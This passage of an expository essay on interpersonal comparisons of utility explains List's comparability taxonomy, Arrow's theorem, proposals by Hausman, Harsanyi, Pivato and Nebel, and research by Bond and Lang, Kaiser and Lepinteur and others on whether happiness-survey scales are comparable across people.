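|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 and 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
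| Doubled: 0.4 and 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Raised by 1: 1.2 and 1.6 | 2.1 | 2.0 | 0.9 | 0.4 |

With the original numbers, X has the higher sum, 1.1 to 1.0. Doubling Bob's numbers is admissible because it preserves everything we know about his preferences, but Y then has the higher sum, 1.6 to 1.3. In moving from X to Y, Ann loses 0.5 of her units and Bob gains 0.4 of his. So Y should rank higher if one of Bob's units is worth more than 1.25 of Ann's, and X should rank higher if it is worth less. We can't determine this rate from their preferences between gambles.

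Two scales therefore don't become one scale just because they have the same name. Putting both people's utilities in a table creates a common metric, because every combination of a person and a trip has a number. But the numbers have only been shown to match each person's own ordering of the trips, and nobody has yet ordered "Ann on trip X" against "Bob on trip Y".

### Levels, units and zeros

List (2002), in *Are Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility Indeterminate?*, distinguishes three kinds of comparison between people:

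- **Levels.** Ann is at least as well off on trip X as Bob is on trip Y.
- **Units.** Ann's loss from switching from X to Y is some definite multiple of Bob's gain.
- **Zeros.** A person is above, at or below a point that means the same for everyone, such as the line between pleasure and pain.

A comparison with zero mentions only one person, but it lets us conclude that anyone above the line is better off than anyone below it. Which of these comparisons are meaningful depends, as List shows, on whether we can choose a separate transformation for each person:

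| Changes we may make to people's utilities | Levels | Units | Zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| A separate multiplier and constant for each person | No | No | No |
| A separate constant for each person, but one multiplier for all | No | Yes | No |
| The same order-preserving change for everyone | Yes | No | No |
| A separate multiplier for each person and no constant | No | No | Yes |
| One multiplier and one constant for everyone | Yes | Yes | No |
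| One multiplier for everyone and no constant | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities belong in the first row. The row we need depends on the decision, and *Two Platitudes about Interpersonal Comparisons* notes that the decision rule typically determines which row that is.

Maximin, which ranks outcomes by how well off the worst-off person is, needs shared levels. With Bob's original numbers, it ranks Y higher, because the lower utility there is 0.4 instead of 0.2. If we raise his numbers by 1, Ann has the lower utility on both trips, and maximin ranks X higher. The same change adds 1 to both trips' sums, so it doesn't affect which sum is higher. Adding up utilities therefore needs shared units but not shared levels, as long as the same people exist in every outcome.

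If one outcome contains an extra person, the zero point matters too, because a person with a utility of 1 raises the total and a person with −1 lowers it. Critical-level utilitarianism subtracts a fixed positive amount, the critical level, from each person's well-being before adding up, so creating a person below that level makes the outcome worse even if the person's life is worth living. This view needs a shared unit and a critical level that represents the same well-being for everyone. Anyone who has both can also compare any two people's levels of well-being by measuring how far each is from the critical level.

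### Arrow's theorem

Many economists have doubted that any of these comparisons is possible. Lionel Robbins argued in 1932 that one person cannot measure by introspection what is going on in another's mind. Kenneth Arrow began his 1951 work on social choice from the view that "interpersonal comparison of utilities has no meaning". He asked whether a rule could still turn everyone's preferences into one social ranking and meet these conditions:

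- The rule gives a complete and transitive ranking, whatever people's preferences are.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, the rule ranks it higher.
- How the rule ranks two options depends only on people's preferences between those two.
- Nobody is a dictator, whose preference for one option over another always prevails.

Arrow proved that when there are at least three options, no such rule exists. Majority voting shows the difficulty. Suppose Ann prefers X to Y to Z, Bob prefers Y to Z to X, and Cat prefers Z to X to Y. Two of the three prefer X to Y, two prefer Y to Z, and two prefer Z to X. The majority preferences form a circle, so they do not give a transitive ranking.

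Adding up utilities would meet all four conditions if the sums were meaningful, but an invariance requirement excludes it. Under this requirement, two sets of utilities that carry the same information must produce the same social ranking. When nothing connects Bob's scale with Ann's, doubling his utilities leaves the information unchanged but changes how the sums rank the trips.

Arrow's result still holds for von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities if we can choose each person's zero and unit separately, even though these utilities contain more information than a ranking. Under the third condition, the rule can use only two numbers from each person when it compares X with Y. By choosing a new zero and unit, we can turn Bob's 0.2 and 0.6 into 0 and 1,000, or any other two numbers in the same order. Doing this separately for each person leaves only the order of each pair, which a ranking already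 gives.

In Sen's framework, a social rule starts from people's utilities, and a separate assumption states which comparisons between people are meaningful. Arrow's theorem covers the case where none are. If units are comparable, adding up utilities meets Arrow's conditions, and if levels are comparable, maximin does. List adds a case in which utilities only rank each person's options, but the zero level means the same thing for everyone. One rule for this case ranks options by how many people are above zero and breaks ties by the preference of one person, Ann. The rule meets all four of Arrow's conditions, and Ann is not a dictator because the count can go against her. It is still unfair to everyone else, since only Ann's preference breaks ties. A rule can therefore escape Arrow's theorem with very little comparability and still be a bad rule.

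The framework shows what follows if people's utilities are comparable, but it doesn't establish that they are. Osborne (1978), in *Interpersonal Comparisons*, thinks it adds to the confusion. We choose the units and zeros, so we can give Ann and Bob a common unit whenever we like, but doing so doesn't show whose gain is larger. Their gains must be comparable before we can measure them against each other, just as one person's pleasures must be comparable before we can measure them. Osborne is right about this, but Sen's assumption of a common unit need not be about our choice of labels. It can mean that there are facts about whose gain is larger and that our numbers have to match them. The question is then whether such facts exist.

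### How people could agree without comparing

The economist I. M. D. Little argued from everyday life that one person's utility can be compared with another's. We say that one person is happier than another after watching how they behave and listening to what they say, and he saw no reason to deny that this is a statement of fact. People also seem to compare utilities when they give a spare theatre ticket to the friend who would enjoy it most.

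Osborne thinks talk of comparing one person's utility with another's is only figurative. If we give Jones a book and Smith a recording, we need to know only that Jones prefers books and Smith prefers recordings. The ballet may rank high among the things we could give Jones and low among the things we could give Smith, and over a series of gifts we can try to do well by both. This account explains many gifts, but it doesn't explain why someone gives up a seat on a crowded bus. A healthy young passenger who gives a seat to a frail one usually thinks that standing would be harder for the other person. No later gift needs to even things out, and knowing that each of them would rather sit than stand does not settle who should have the seat.

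In *How We May Have Been Misled into Believing in the Interpersonal Comparability of Utility*, Narens and Luce (1983) accept that couples and friends often come to agree about whose preference is stronger, but show that complete agreement is possible without any true comparison. Suppose Ann doubles Bob's utilities when she compares them with her own, and Bob halves Ann's when he compares them with his. Ann compares 0.9 for herself on trip X with 1.2 for Bob on trip Y. Bob compares 0.45 for Ann on X with 0.6 for himself on Y. Both conclude that Y means more to Bob than X means to Ann, and they will agree about every other pair of outcomes too.

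But if they had taken each other's numbers at face value, they would have agreed just as completely that X means more to Ann, by 0.9 to 0.6. Ann can apply any increasing function g to Bob's utilities, and they will agree if he applies its inverse to hers. They may also agree about which combinations of outcomes are better for them jointly. If they both judge this by adding the two utilities, g must multiply by one constant and add another, but many such functions are still possible.

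Narens and Luce suspect that the agreement people reach depends on where they start and on the order of their experiences together. They propose a test with three people. Suppose Ann and Bob agree to treat one of Bob's units as worth two of Ann's, and Bob and Cat independently agree to treat one of Cat's as worth three of Bob's. If they have found a real common scale, Ann and Cat should independently agree that one of Cat's units is worth six of Ann's. Narens and Luce predict that such rates will usually be inconsistent. As evidence, they cite the common experience of introducing two friends who ought to get along and seeing unexpected conflicts arise.

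That is weak evidence, and even a proper experiment would be hard to interpret. If the rates did not fit together, people might be bad at estimating real differences. If they did fit, all three people might have learned the same social convention about whose wishes count for more. The example of Ann and Bob is more persuasive than the prediction because it shows that two people can agree about everything and still have no common scale.

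### Matching best with best and worst with worst

One way to create a shared scale is to set everyone's worst option to 0 and best option to 1. We applied this zero–one rule to Ann and Bob at the start, and it favours X by 1.1 to 1.0. The philosopher Daniel Hausman argued in 1995 that if well-being is the satisfaction of preferences, this rule is the only correct way to compare well-being between people. The rule needs preferences to have a top and a bottom. In its summary of Hausman, the Effective Altruism Forum post *the impossibility of interpersonal utility comparisons* explains that without these limits every option would be infinitely far from both ends of the scale.

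Hausman thought the rule unfair and did not recommend it. He concluded that well-being cannot be the satisfaction of preferences. One possible objection to the rule is that it treats the gap between Bob's best and worst trips as equal to the gap between Ann's, even if Bob would be fairly content on any trip and camping would make Ann miserable. Weintraub, in *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, replies that Hausman has not shown that the zero–one rule is the only way to compare preferences.

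The rule also makes the result depend on options that nobody will choose. Suppose Ann hears about a cruise so good that Rome falls from 1 to 0.5 on her scale, while Bob likes the cruise only as much as his least favourite trip. Her utilities for X and Y fall to 0.45 and 0.2, and Y now has the higher total, 0.8 to 0.65. Neither person feels any differently about X or Y, so it is hard to see why hearing about the cruise should change the choice from X, which Ann prefers, to Y.

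*Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* rejects the earlier proposals of this kind and recommends rescaling everyone's utilities to have the same variance, a measure of how widely they spread around their average. The argument is that this gives each person an equal say. That may be a good reason to count votes or preferences this way, but people can have an equal say in a decision even when much more is at stake for some than for others.

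### Counting noticeable differences

In 1881 the economist Francis Edgeworth proposed measuring pleasure in units of the smallest increase a person can notice, and counting each unit equally for everyone. Argenziano and Gilboa (2018), in *Perception-Theoretic Foundations of Weighted Utilitarianism*, develop the idea from an observation by Luce about sugar in coffee. A drinker cannot detect one added grain and so is indifferent between cups that differ by a single grain, but enough added grains make a detectable difference. In Luce's model, a person prefers a to b only if the difference in utility, u(a) − u(b), is greater than a threshold called the just-noticeable difference.

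Suppose Ann's threshold for noticing a difference in utility is 0.1 and Bob's is 0.05. If we switch from X to Y, Ann loses five noticeable steps and Bob gains eight, so Y has the higher total. Doubling Bob's utilities also doubles his threshold, so he still gains eight steps. The threshold therefore gives us a unit that does not depend on our choice of numbers. It does not let us compare their levels of well-being, because we can know how many steps separate two outcomes for Bob without knowing how well off he is in either compared with Ann.

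Argenziano and Gilboa also derive the sum of utilities from a simple axiom. If a change affects only one person's goods, society should prefer it if and only if that person does. This implies that society is indifferent to any change the person cannot notice, so one noticeable step for Ann counts as much as one for Bob. Argenziano and Gilboa show that, at least among allocations whose utilities are whole numbers of steps apart, society must then add up utilities, weighting each person's by the inverse of the smallest difference in utility that person can notice.

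Argenziano and Gilboa raise the main objection themselves. Suppose we have a fine bottle of wine and an ordinary one to give to two people, a connoisseur who notices many steps of difference between the wines and someone who notices few. Counting these steps gives the fine wine to the connoisseur, even though the connoisseur may have acquired a refined palate by being rich enough to drink good wine. They answer that the other person could learn to appreciate it too, so we should count the steps that both people might enjoy in the future.

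This helps if the other person can learn, but if they cannot, the connoisseur would still get the fine wine. A more basic difficulty is that a person who can tell two mild pains apart does not necessarily suffer more from them than someone who cannot. The thresholds measure what people notice, and treating one person's step as equal in value to another's requires a further moral or psychological assumption.

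### Imagining being someone else

In Harsanyi's approach, an observer imagines living as each person, with that person's tastes as well as circumstances. An extended preference is a preference between two such lives, for example between being Ann on trip X and being Bob on trip Y. If the observer's extended preferences are complete and transitive, they order all the combinations of person and trip, which our table of utilities did not do.

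Observers may disagree. An anxious observer may think Ann's dislike of camping matters enormously, while a relaxed one may not. Browning and Veit (2021), in *Does utilitarianism need a rethink?*, a review of a book by Louis Narens and the philosopher Brian Skyrms, agree with the book that this disagreement is a problem for methods based on empathy. According to the forum post on Hausman, he objected that nothing counts as evidence for an extended preference if well-being is only the satisfaction of preferences. The observer cannot appeal to how Ann and Bob feel, because on that view well-being does not consist of feelings.

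Harsanyi appealed to scientific method to limit the disagreement. He argued that if two people have similar preferences and react in similar ways, we should not suppose a hidden difference between their utilities. List considers a case in which we know all of Ann's and Bob's preferences and have a perfect record of their expressions, words and brain activity. Even if both respond to good news in exactly the same way, all the evidence is consistent with Bob feeling a thousand times more than Ann and showing a thousandth as much of each feeling.

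List compares this to the philosopher W. V. Quine's argument about translation. A speaker of an unfamiliar language says "gavagai" whenever a rabbit appears. Both "rabbit" and "undetached rabbit part" fit everything the speaker does, given suitable changes to the rest of the translation, so the evidence underdetermines the translation. If no further fact settles which translation is correct, the translation is also indeterminate. But people still translate, and they have good reasons to prefer "rabbit".

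List argues that interpersonal comparisons are likewise possible even if evidence alone does not determine them. We could assume that the same expressions go with the same utilities in everyone, because this is simpler than supposing hidden differences. Or we could choose a state of severe deprivation and a state of having all one needs, and decide for moral reasons that each has the same utility for everyone. Either assumption, with the right evidence about preferences, is enough to connect different people's utility scales.

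This explains how comparisons can avoid being arbitrary, but the analogy with translation is limited. It matters little whether we translate a speaker's word as "rabbit" or "undetached rabbit part" if both fit everything the speaker does, but the choice between two rates decides whether Ann or Bob gets the preferred holiday. Bob could accept that List's assumption is simple and still ask why simplicity should count against him if he really feels more than he shows.

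Narens and Skyrms think there is no true rate to find. They think people should agree on a convention through discussion, and that the resulting comparisons express how those people want to treat each other. They also suggest avoiding the comparison by multiplying utilities instead of adding them. In our example, this gives 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 for X and 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24 for Y. Doubling Bob's utilities doubles both products, so Y still ranks higher.

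But multiplication needs a fixed zero. If we raise Bob's utilities by 1, the products become 1.08 and 0.64, and X wins. Narens and Skyrms therefore propose fixing the zero at the line between pleasure and pain. Browning and Veit point out that this rule still cannot deal with outcomes that mix pleasure and pain, or compare groups with different members. They also doubt that the rule is needed. Since people have similar bodies and a shared evolutionary history, there may well be facts about how intense one person's feelings are compared with another's, even if nobody can yet measure them.

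### Rough comparisons

A rough rate may be useful even if nobody can know the exact one. Sen asked whether the emperor Nero gained more from the burning of Rome than all the other Romans lost. Hardly anyone needs an exact rate to answer this. Sen proposed allowing a range of weights on people's utilities and accepting a comparison only when it holds for every weight in the range. If one of Bob's units is worth between 0.5 and 1.2 of Ann's, X has the higher sum at every rate. If the range is from 0.5 to 2, Y has the higher sum at some rates, so the trips remain unranked. This is the multi-utility method we used for the tenant's flats, applied to people instead of quiet and light.

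Pivato (2010), in *Approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, models rough comparisons as an incomplete ordering of combinations of a mind and its physical circumstances. In one version, everybody's utilities have the same unit, but their zeros may differ, and may differ more between people who are psychologically less alike. Suppose Ann's and Bob's zeros differ by at most 0.3. On trip X, Ann has a utility of 0.9 and Bob has 0.2, so she is better off even if we add 0.3 to his. On trip Y, she has 0.4 and he has 0.6, and the gap is too small to tell who is better off. In another version, people share a zero but may have different units, so anyone above zero is better off than anyone below it, however different the two people are.

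Pivato thinks people already compare the well-being of different selves within their own lives. Someone who remembers being unhappy in an old job compares two selves with different moods, beliefs and desires, and someone deciding whether to go into therapy compares possible future selves. If people can do this, Pivato argues, it is plausible that they can also make at least some comparisons with others. The argument shows that such psychological changes do not rule out comparison. But people can remember their own past and have no memory of being someone else, so their ability to compare their own selves is only limited evidence that they can compare themselves with others.

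Pivato's ordering is supposed to represent objective facts about who is better off, while Harsanyi's extended preferences represent one observer's sympathies. When Pivato's ordering leaves a comparison undecided, we may not know the answer, or there may be no answer.

Even an apparently safe rule for building such an ordering can fail. Suppose we say that one person is better off than another whenever the first has more of every good thing, and that each person is the judge of their own trade-offs. Pivato explains a result by Prasanta Pattanaik and Yongsheng Xu which shows that these principles conflict. Let each flat again have a score for quiet and a score for light, and suppose Ann cares more about quiet and Bob more about light:

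1. Bob in a (1, 2) flat is worse off than Ann in a (1.01, 2.01) flat, because hers is better on both counts.
2. Ann in the (1.01, 2.01) flat is worse off than she would be in a (2, 1) flat, because she prefers quiet.
3. Ann in the (2, 1) flat is worse off than Bob in a (2.01, 1.01) flat, because his is better on both counts.
4. Bob in the (2.01, 1.01) flat is worse off than he would be in the (1, 2) flat, because he prefers light.

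By transitivity, Bob is worse off in the (1, 2) flat than he is in that same flat, which is impossible. So we cannot assume that equal amounts of quiet and light make Ann and Bob equally well off, or even that slightly more of both makes one better off than the other. A rough comparison has to allow for differences in what people care about.

### Welfare as a quantity with units

Even if we could compare people's welfare, we would still have to be careful with the zero and the unit. Nebel (2021), in *Utils and Shmutils*, gives a case in which moving the zero reverses a choice. The case uses a rule that adds up the square roots of people's welfare, so that a benefit counts for more when it goes to somebody worse off. Negative numbers have no real square roots, and one possible fix is to set the zero at the lowest level anyone has in any available outcome.

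Suppose Ann and Bob are equally miserable, and we can either benefit both by 1 unit or benefit Bob alone by 3. With the zero at their present level, the outcomes are (1, 1) and (0, 3). The rule gives √1 + √1 = 2 for the first and √0 + √3 ≈ 1.73 for the second, so we should benefit both. If we add a third option that would make each of them 100 units worse off, the zero moves down by 100, and the first two outcomes become (101, 101) and (100, 103). The sums of their square roots are now about 20.10 and 20.15, so adding an option that nobody wants has reversed the choice, and we should benefit Bob alone.

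Adding the utilities would favour Bob's larger benefit both times, by 3 to 2 and then by 203 to 202. The square-root rule works only if zero has a real meaning, and the repair fails because it moves the zero whenever the options change.

Nebel's main argument concerns the unit. If welfare has a ratio scale, multiplying everyone's welfare numbers by 10 seems to change only the unit. The legal scholar Matthew Adler and others conclude that such multiplication must never change how a rule ranks outcomes. This requirement would exclude many views, including critical-level utilitarianism. Suppose the critical level is 5. Ann has welfare 10 in each of two worlds, and Bob exists only in the second, with welfare 1. After we subtract 5 for each person, the totals are 5 and 1, so Bob's existence makes things worse. If we multiply everyone's welfare by 10 but leave the critical level at 5, the totals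 are 95 and 100, so his existence makes things better.

Nebel replies that Adler has confused a change of unit with a change in welfare. A length is a quantity such as 2 metres, not just the number 2. Likewise, a level of welfare is a quantity such as 2 utils, where the util is an arbitrary unit. If we switch to a smaller unit, the shmutil, with 10 shmutils to the util, Ann has 100 shmutils and Bob has 10, but the critical level of 5 utils also becomes 50 shmutils. The total is then 50 without Bob and 10 with him, so his existence still makes things worse. To get the opposite result, we would have to give Ann and Bob ten times as much welfare, and it isn't strange that a real change in their lives would change which outcome is better.

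Critical-level views require only a particular amount of welfare to serve as the critical level, which answers the charge that they require a natural unit of welfare. Similarly, water at ordinary pressure boils at a particular temperature, whether we measure it in Celsius or Fahrenheit. Nebel admits that adding such an amount makes a theory less simple, but thinks this could be worth accepting if the theory is morally attractive.

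Nebel's proposal also helps explain what went wrong when we doubled Bob's utilities. If his welfare and Ann's are amounts of one quantity, their scales may be like feet and metres. Doubling his numbers then only halves his unit, and the choice between X and Y stays the same once we adjust the conversion rate between his unit and Ann's. But if they are not amounts of one quantity, adding his utilities to hers is like adding metres to kilograms, and there is no rate to adjust. Nebel assumes that different people's welfare is of one kind, as does almost everyone who adds it up. Nobody can establish this from Ann's and Bob's preferences between gambles, because those preferences would be the same whether or not the assumption was true.

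## Happiness surveys that use the same answer scale

Instead of working out Ann's and Bob's utilities from gambles, a researcher could simply ask them both how satisfied they are with their lives, from 0 to 10. This is the plainest case of a common metric, since everybody answers the same question with the same eleven numbers. Researchers rarely use the answers to compare two individuals. They compare group averages, for example to find out whether married people are happier than single people or whether a country has become happier. These comparisons rest on three assumptions:

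- **Shared labels.** People who are equally satisfied give the same answer. This fails if Bob calls a life a 6 when Ann would call an equally satisfying one a 7.
- **Equal steps.** Going from 3 to 4 is as large an increase in satisfaction as going from 7 to 8. Otherwise the scale is only ordinal.
- **Stable use.** Someone who is equally satisfied in two different years gives the same answer in both.

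Any of these conditions can fail while the others hold. For instance, everyone might use the labels in the same way, but the step from 9 to 10 might be a much bigger change in happiness than the step from 5 to 6. Averaging over a large group mostly cancels out random quirks in how individuals answer, but it doesn't remove differences in how whole groups use the scale, or in how people use it from one decade to the next.

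### Whether groups use the labels alike

A question has measurement invariance across two groups if people with the same underlying level of satisfaction are equally likely to give each answer, whichever group they belong to. The groups can also be the same people in different years.

Psychologists usually test for invariance with several questions about the same thing. They model each answer as a starting value, plus some multiple of the person's underlying satisfaction, plus random error. They first let the starting values and multiples differ between the groups, then require them to be the same and check whether the model fits the answers noticeably worse. To compare averages, they need both the multiples and the starting values to match. But the test can miss it when one group inflates its answers to every question by a similar amount, because the data can look the same as if that group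 were more satisfied.

The economists Timothy Bond and Kevin Lang, in *The sad truth about happiness scales* (2019), report a version of the test that needs only one question. They assume that people move up to the next answer when their happiness passes a cutoff, and that happiness in each group follows a normal distribution (a bell curve). Fixing the first two cutoffs at 0 and 1 sets the scale, and any further cutoffs can then differ between groups. Three answers have only two cutoffs, so the question needs at least four answers.

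Bond and Lang (2018) rejected equal cutoffs in every case where they could run this test. In British data, people gave the highest answers at lower levels of satisfaction in years when they were disabled. Some of the apparent adaptation to disability may therefore be a change in how people answer, not in how satisfied they are. But the test assumes that happiness follows a normal distribution or some simple transformation of one. If it doesn't, the test can reject equal cutoffs even when the groups use the labels the same way.

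Some people also choose only a few prominent numbers on the scale, such as 0, 5 and 10. Barrington-Leigh (2024) finds that education predicts who does this. Earlier studies had found, puzzlingly, that education adds little or nothing to life satisfaction once they account for income, and allowing for this habit helps explain why.

### How relabelling can reverse an average

Bond and Lang's main argument works even if everyone uses the labels alike. For a small example, suppose that two groups of ten people answer a question about happiness, and we can number the answers in two ways:

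| Answer | People in group A | People in group B | First labelling | Second labelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not too happy | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Pretty happy | 8 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Very happy | 1 | 3 | 3 | 5 |

Group A has the higher average under the first labelling, 2.0 to 1.9, but group B has the higher average under the second, 2.5 to 2.2. Both labellings keep the answers in order, so if the scale is ordinal, both are admissible and the comparison of averages is not meaningful.

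The ranking of two groups by average happiness can reverse when the sizes of the steps between labels change. A group's average is the value of the lowest label plus, for each step up the scale, the size of the step times the share of people who answered above that step. In group A, 90% of people are above the first step and 10% are above the second, while in group B the shares are 60% and 30%. Group B therefore has the higher average whenever the second step is more than 1.5 times as large as the first.

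Now suppose that one person in group B is not too happy, six are pretty happy and three are very happy. Then 90% of the group are at least pretty happy and 30% are very happy, and no labelling that keeps the order can put group A ahead. Statisticians call this first-order stochastic dominance, which means that one group's share of people above any point on the scale is at least as large as the other's. This is the multi-utility method again, with one scoring rule for each possible labelling.

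Bond and Lang argue that dominance among the answers is still not enough, because each answer covers a range of happiness. Two people who are both "pretty happy" need not be equally happy, so one group must dominate the other in the underlying levels. If we assume nothing about how people are spread within each range, a question with three answers can rank one group above another only when all of these hold:

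- nobody in the happier group gives the lowest answer;
- nobody in the other group gives the highest answer;
- the share of the happier group giving the highest answer is at least as large as the share of the other group giving the middle one.

No real comparison that Bond and Lang examined came close to such a clean separation, since almost every group had people giving every answer.

Researchers usually deal with this by assuming that happiness is normally distributed in each group. But if the two distributions have different spreads, their cumulative curves always cross, so neither group is happier at every level. In one of Bond and Lang's examples, 20% of the first group are not too happy, 60% are pretty happy and 20% are very happy. In the second group the shares are 19%, 53% and 28%, so it looks happier whatever numbers we give the three answers, as long as they keep the same order.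 Its estimated average is also higher (0.60 to 0.50), but its spread is wider (0.68 to 0.59). It therefore has more people at the very bottom as well as at the top, and if we stretch out the differences at the bottom enough, the first group has the higher average.

We can stretch the top of the scale by replacing each level of happiness h with e^(ch), where c is a positive number. If happiness in a group is normally distributed with average μ and spread σ, the group's new average is e^(cμ + c²σ²/2). As c grows, the term containing σ grows faster than the term containing μ, so a group with a wider spread eventually overtakes one with a higher original average. A mirror-image formula stretches the bottom. Under the normal assumption, some relabelling can reverse the ranking of two groups unless their spreads are exactly equal, which a sample can never establish.

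Comparing medians avoids the problem, because relabelling does not change which group's middle person is happier. But a median does not measure how badly off the least happy people are. In the table, the middle person in each group is "pretty happy", even though four people in group B are "not too happy" and only one person in group A is.

### The published findings

Bond and Lang applied the argument to nine well-known happiness findings, which concern national income, age, unemployment and inflation, differences between countries, a housing programme, marriage, children, the declining happiness of American women, and disability. They could reverse each finding, though some reversals required stretching the scale much more than others.

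Married British men were happier on average than men who had never married, but modestly stretching the top of the scale reversed this result. Happiness on the stretched scale was less skewed than income is in the United States. Reversing the same result for women required stretching the bottom of the scale so far that about 99.9% of married women were happier than the average for their group. The finding that disability lowers happiness was also hard to reverse, and Bond and Lang themselves find it easy to believe that it would hold under many labellings.

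Country rankings were much less stable. Among 59 countries surveyed between 2010 and 2014, Nigeria ranked fifth when happiness was assumed to be normally distributed, first when the top of the distribution was stretched and last when the bottom was stretched. Uzbekistan stayed in the top eight and Iraq in the bottom ten whichever distribution was used.

Policy conclusions about unemployment and inflation can depend heavily on the labels. An earlier study had found that a percentage point of unemployment lowers national happiness about 1.7 times as much as a point of inflation. Bond and Lang reproduced this ratio with a normal distribution, but a slight stretch at the top made the two appear equally harmful, and a similar stretch at the bottom raised the ratio to about 2.1. They point out that stretching the bottom has the same effect on the average as giving more weight to the least happy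 people, whom unemployment probably hurts most. Relabelling can therefore express a different view of either how happy people are or whose happiness matters most.

### How unequal the steps are

Bond and Lang treat all order-preserving labellings as equally defensible. Many of their critics reply that some labellings are far more plausible than others, and have looked for evidence of how people use the numbers.

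People's actions after answering are one source of evidence. In *The scientific value of numerical measures of human feelings*, Kaiser and Oswald (2022) used about 700,000 observations from surveys that followed the same people over time in Germany, the United Kingdom and Australia. People who gave lower ratings were more likely to leave their neighbourhood, partner or job later, and to go to hospital. A single rating predicted these events better than a set of social and economic facts about the person. The relationship was close to a straight line, so each one-point drop in satisfaction went with a similar rise in the chance of leaving.

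The predictions show that the ratings carry information, but Bond and Lang had already argued that this doesn't make the steps equal. Test scores predict wages, and hardly anyone thinks that equal differences in scores are equal differences in knowledge. The straight line is better evidence, but it implies equal steps only if equal drops in satisfaction produce equal increases in the chance of leaving. If people put up with mild dissatisfaction and then suddenly leave, a straight line would mean that the steps are unequal. The uneven steps would then have to offset the uneven response to dissatisfaction in jobs, relationships and housing alike, which would be a coincidence unless people decide to leave all three in much the same way. Kaiser also noted, in Oxford Sparks' *Feelings 'ratings' are highly predictive of future behaviour*, that someone still had to check whether the relationship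 differs between groups, such as men and women.

The philosopher Michael Plant suggests that people might use scales alike because they want others to understand their answers. They look for the interpretation others are most likely to choose, and the obvious one is equal steps between two realistic extremes. In *A Happy Probability* (2024), he argues that we should ask how close ratings come to being cardinal, not just whether they are cardinal or ordinal. This seems right, since a slightly inaccurate thermometer is still useful. But Plant's explanation works best for people who have similar extremes in mind, and a farmer in Nigeria and a lawyer in Sweden may have very different ideas of the best realistic life.

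Kaiser and Lepinteur (2025), in *Measuring the Unmeasurable*, try to measure how unequal the steps are. They define C as the standard deviation of the step sizes divided by the largest standard deviation possible on that scale. C is 0 when all steps are equal and 1 when a single step covers the whole scale. In our example, group B overtakes group A when the two steps take up 40% and 60% of the scale, which gives a C of 0.2. The second labelling, with steps of 1 and 3, has a C of 0.5.

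In April 2026, Kaiser and Lepinteur asked 1,127 adults in the United States and the United Kingdom to rate their life satisfaction from 0 to 10. The respondents then arranged the numbers along a line to show how far apart they had taken them to be. Each number started at a random position, so that nobody could produce equal steps by leaving them alone. Among those who passed the checks, the average C was about 0.17. About 36% said they wanted the steps to be equal, and very few had a C above 0.5. Kaiser and Lepinteur also had people rate their own height from 0 to 10 and compared the ratings with their actual heights, which gave a C of about 0.14.

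They then re-ran the analyses in 73 economics papers on well-being, which contained 28,522 estimates in all. About 60% of the estimates could change direction under some relabelling, but only about 25% could if C had to stay within the plausible range, up to 0.2. Within that range, almost none of the estimates that the papers based their conclusions on could change direction if they were statistically significant at the 5% level. So most published claims about whether something raises or lowers well-being seem to hold even if the steps are unequal, provided that the original evidence was strong.

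Claims about how much things matter are less secure. In American data, if the steps on the answer scale are equal, someone on a median income of $54,000 would need about $226,000 more a year to make up for being unemployed. If C can be as high as 0.2, the figure could be anywhere from $186,000 to $312,000.

Kaiser and Lepinteur also address the worry that each answer covers a range of satisfaction levels. They collected life satisfaction both in separate categories and on a continuous scale, and the results were nearly identical. But people may space numbers evenly on a line out of habit, without knowing whether their feelings are evenly spaced too. Asking people to rate their height avoids this problem because height can be measured in a standard unit, but people may not rate their lives the way they rate their height.

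The two sides also disagree about what the numbers are supposed to represent. Kaiser and Lepinteur's results matter only if differences in satisfaction have definite sizes, which the steps on the scale can represent well or badly. If satisfaction has only an order, no labelling is more accurate than another, and evidence about how people space the numbers describes a convention. Bond and Lang's argument is then correct, but some consequences of the order-only view are hard to accept. We would have to deny, for example, that going from despair to contentment is a bigger improvement than going from contentment to slightly greater contentment.

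### Correcting for differences between people

Even equal steps would not make Ann's 7 the same as Bob's. In *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being*, Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2023) try to estimate how people differ in their use of a scale. They use calibration questions, which should have the same true answer for everybody. They gave 18 of these questions to 3,358 American workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. In nine, respondents rated a feature of a picture, such as how dark a circle is or how curvy a line is. In the other nine, they read about a situation, for example how well someone remembers things, and rated it as if it were their own. They answered on a scale from 0 to 100, as they did for questions about their real lives.

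Suppose the average respondent rates three circles 20, 50 and 80 for darkness, and Bob rates them 35, 50 and 65. Bob's answers equal 25 plus half the average respondent's. If he rates his life satisfaction in the same way, a 65 from him corresponds to an 80 from the average respondent, because 25 + 0.5 × 80 = 65. Benjamin and colleagues call the two numbers that describe his scale use a shifter and a stretcher. They correct results for whole groups because estimates of these numbers from only a few questions per person are too noisy to correct individual answers reliably.

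The correction barely changed how life satisfaction varied with income, marriage, religion and other characteristics, but it changed several of the results for anxiety. Average life satisfaction was near 70, a part of the scale that different groups used in similar ways. The average for freedom from anxiety was near 55, where groups differed more in how they used the scale. A survey can therefore be fairly safe for comparing groups on one question and misleading on another, even when the same people answer both on the same scale.

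Estimates of inequality changed the most. The variance of well-being fell by more than half, with about four-fifths of the drop coming from removing random errors in people's answers and the rest from removing differences in scale use. Benjamin and colleagues also tested the method on questions with known answers. When people rated their own height from 0 to 100, the relationship between their ratings and actual height, ideally 1, rose from 0.49 to 0.85 after the correction. For weight, it rose from 0.40 to 0.91.

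These improvements are impressive, but the method assumes that people rate their lives much as they rate the calibration questions. Benjamin and colleagues estimate that only about three-fifths of the variation in scale use is common to all kinds of question. People who gave higher ratings to the pictures gave only slightly higher ratings to their lives, with a correlation of 0.12. The correlation was 0.39 for the described situations, but this may be partly because people filled in missing details from their own lives. If so, the correction would remove some real differences in well-being.

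Two reviewers for The Unjournal, which publishes evaluations of research papers, praised the method but wanted stronger evidence. Alberto Prati doubted whether the method would work with only two or three calibration questions, which may be all a large survey has room for. Caspar Kaiser asked for more diverse samples. Benjamin and colleagues are preparing a revision with data from a large representative panel, the Understanding America Study.

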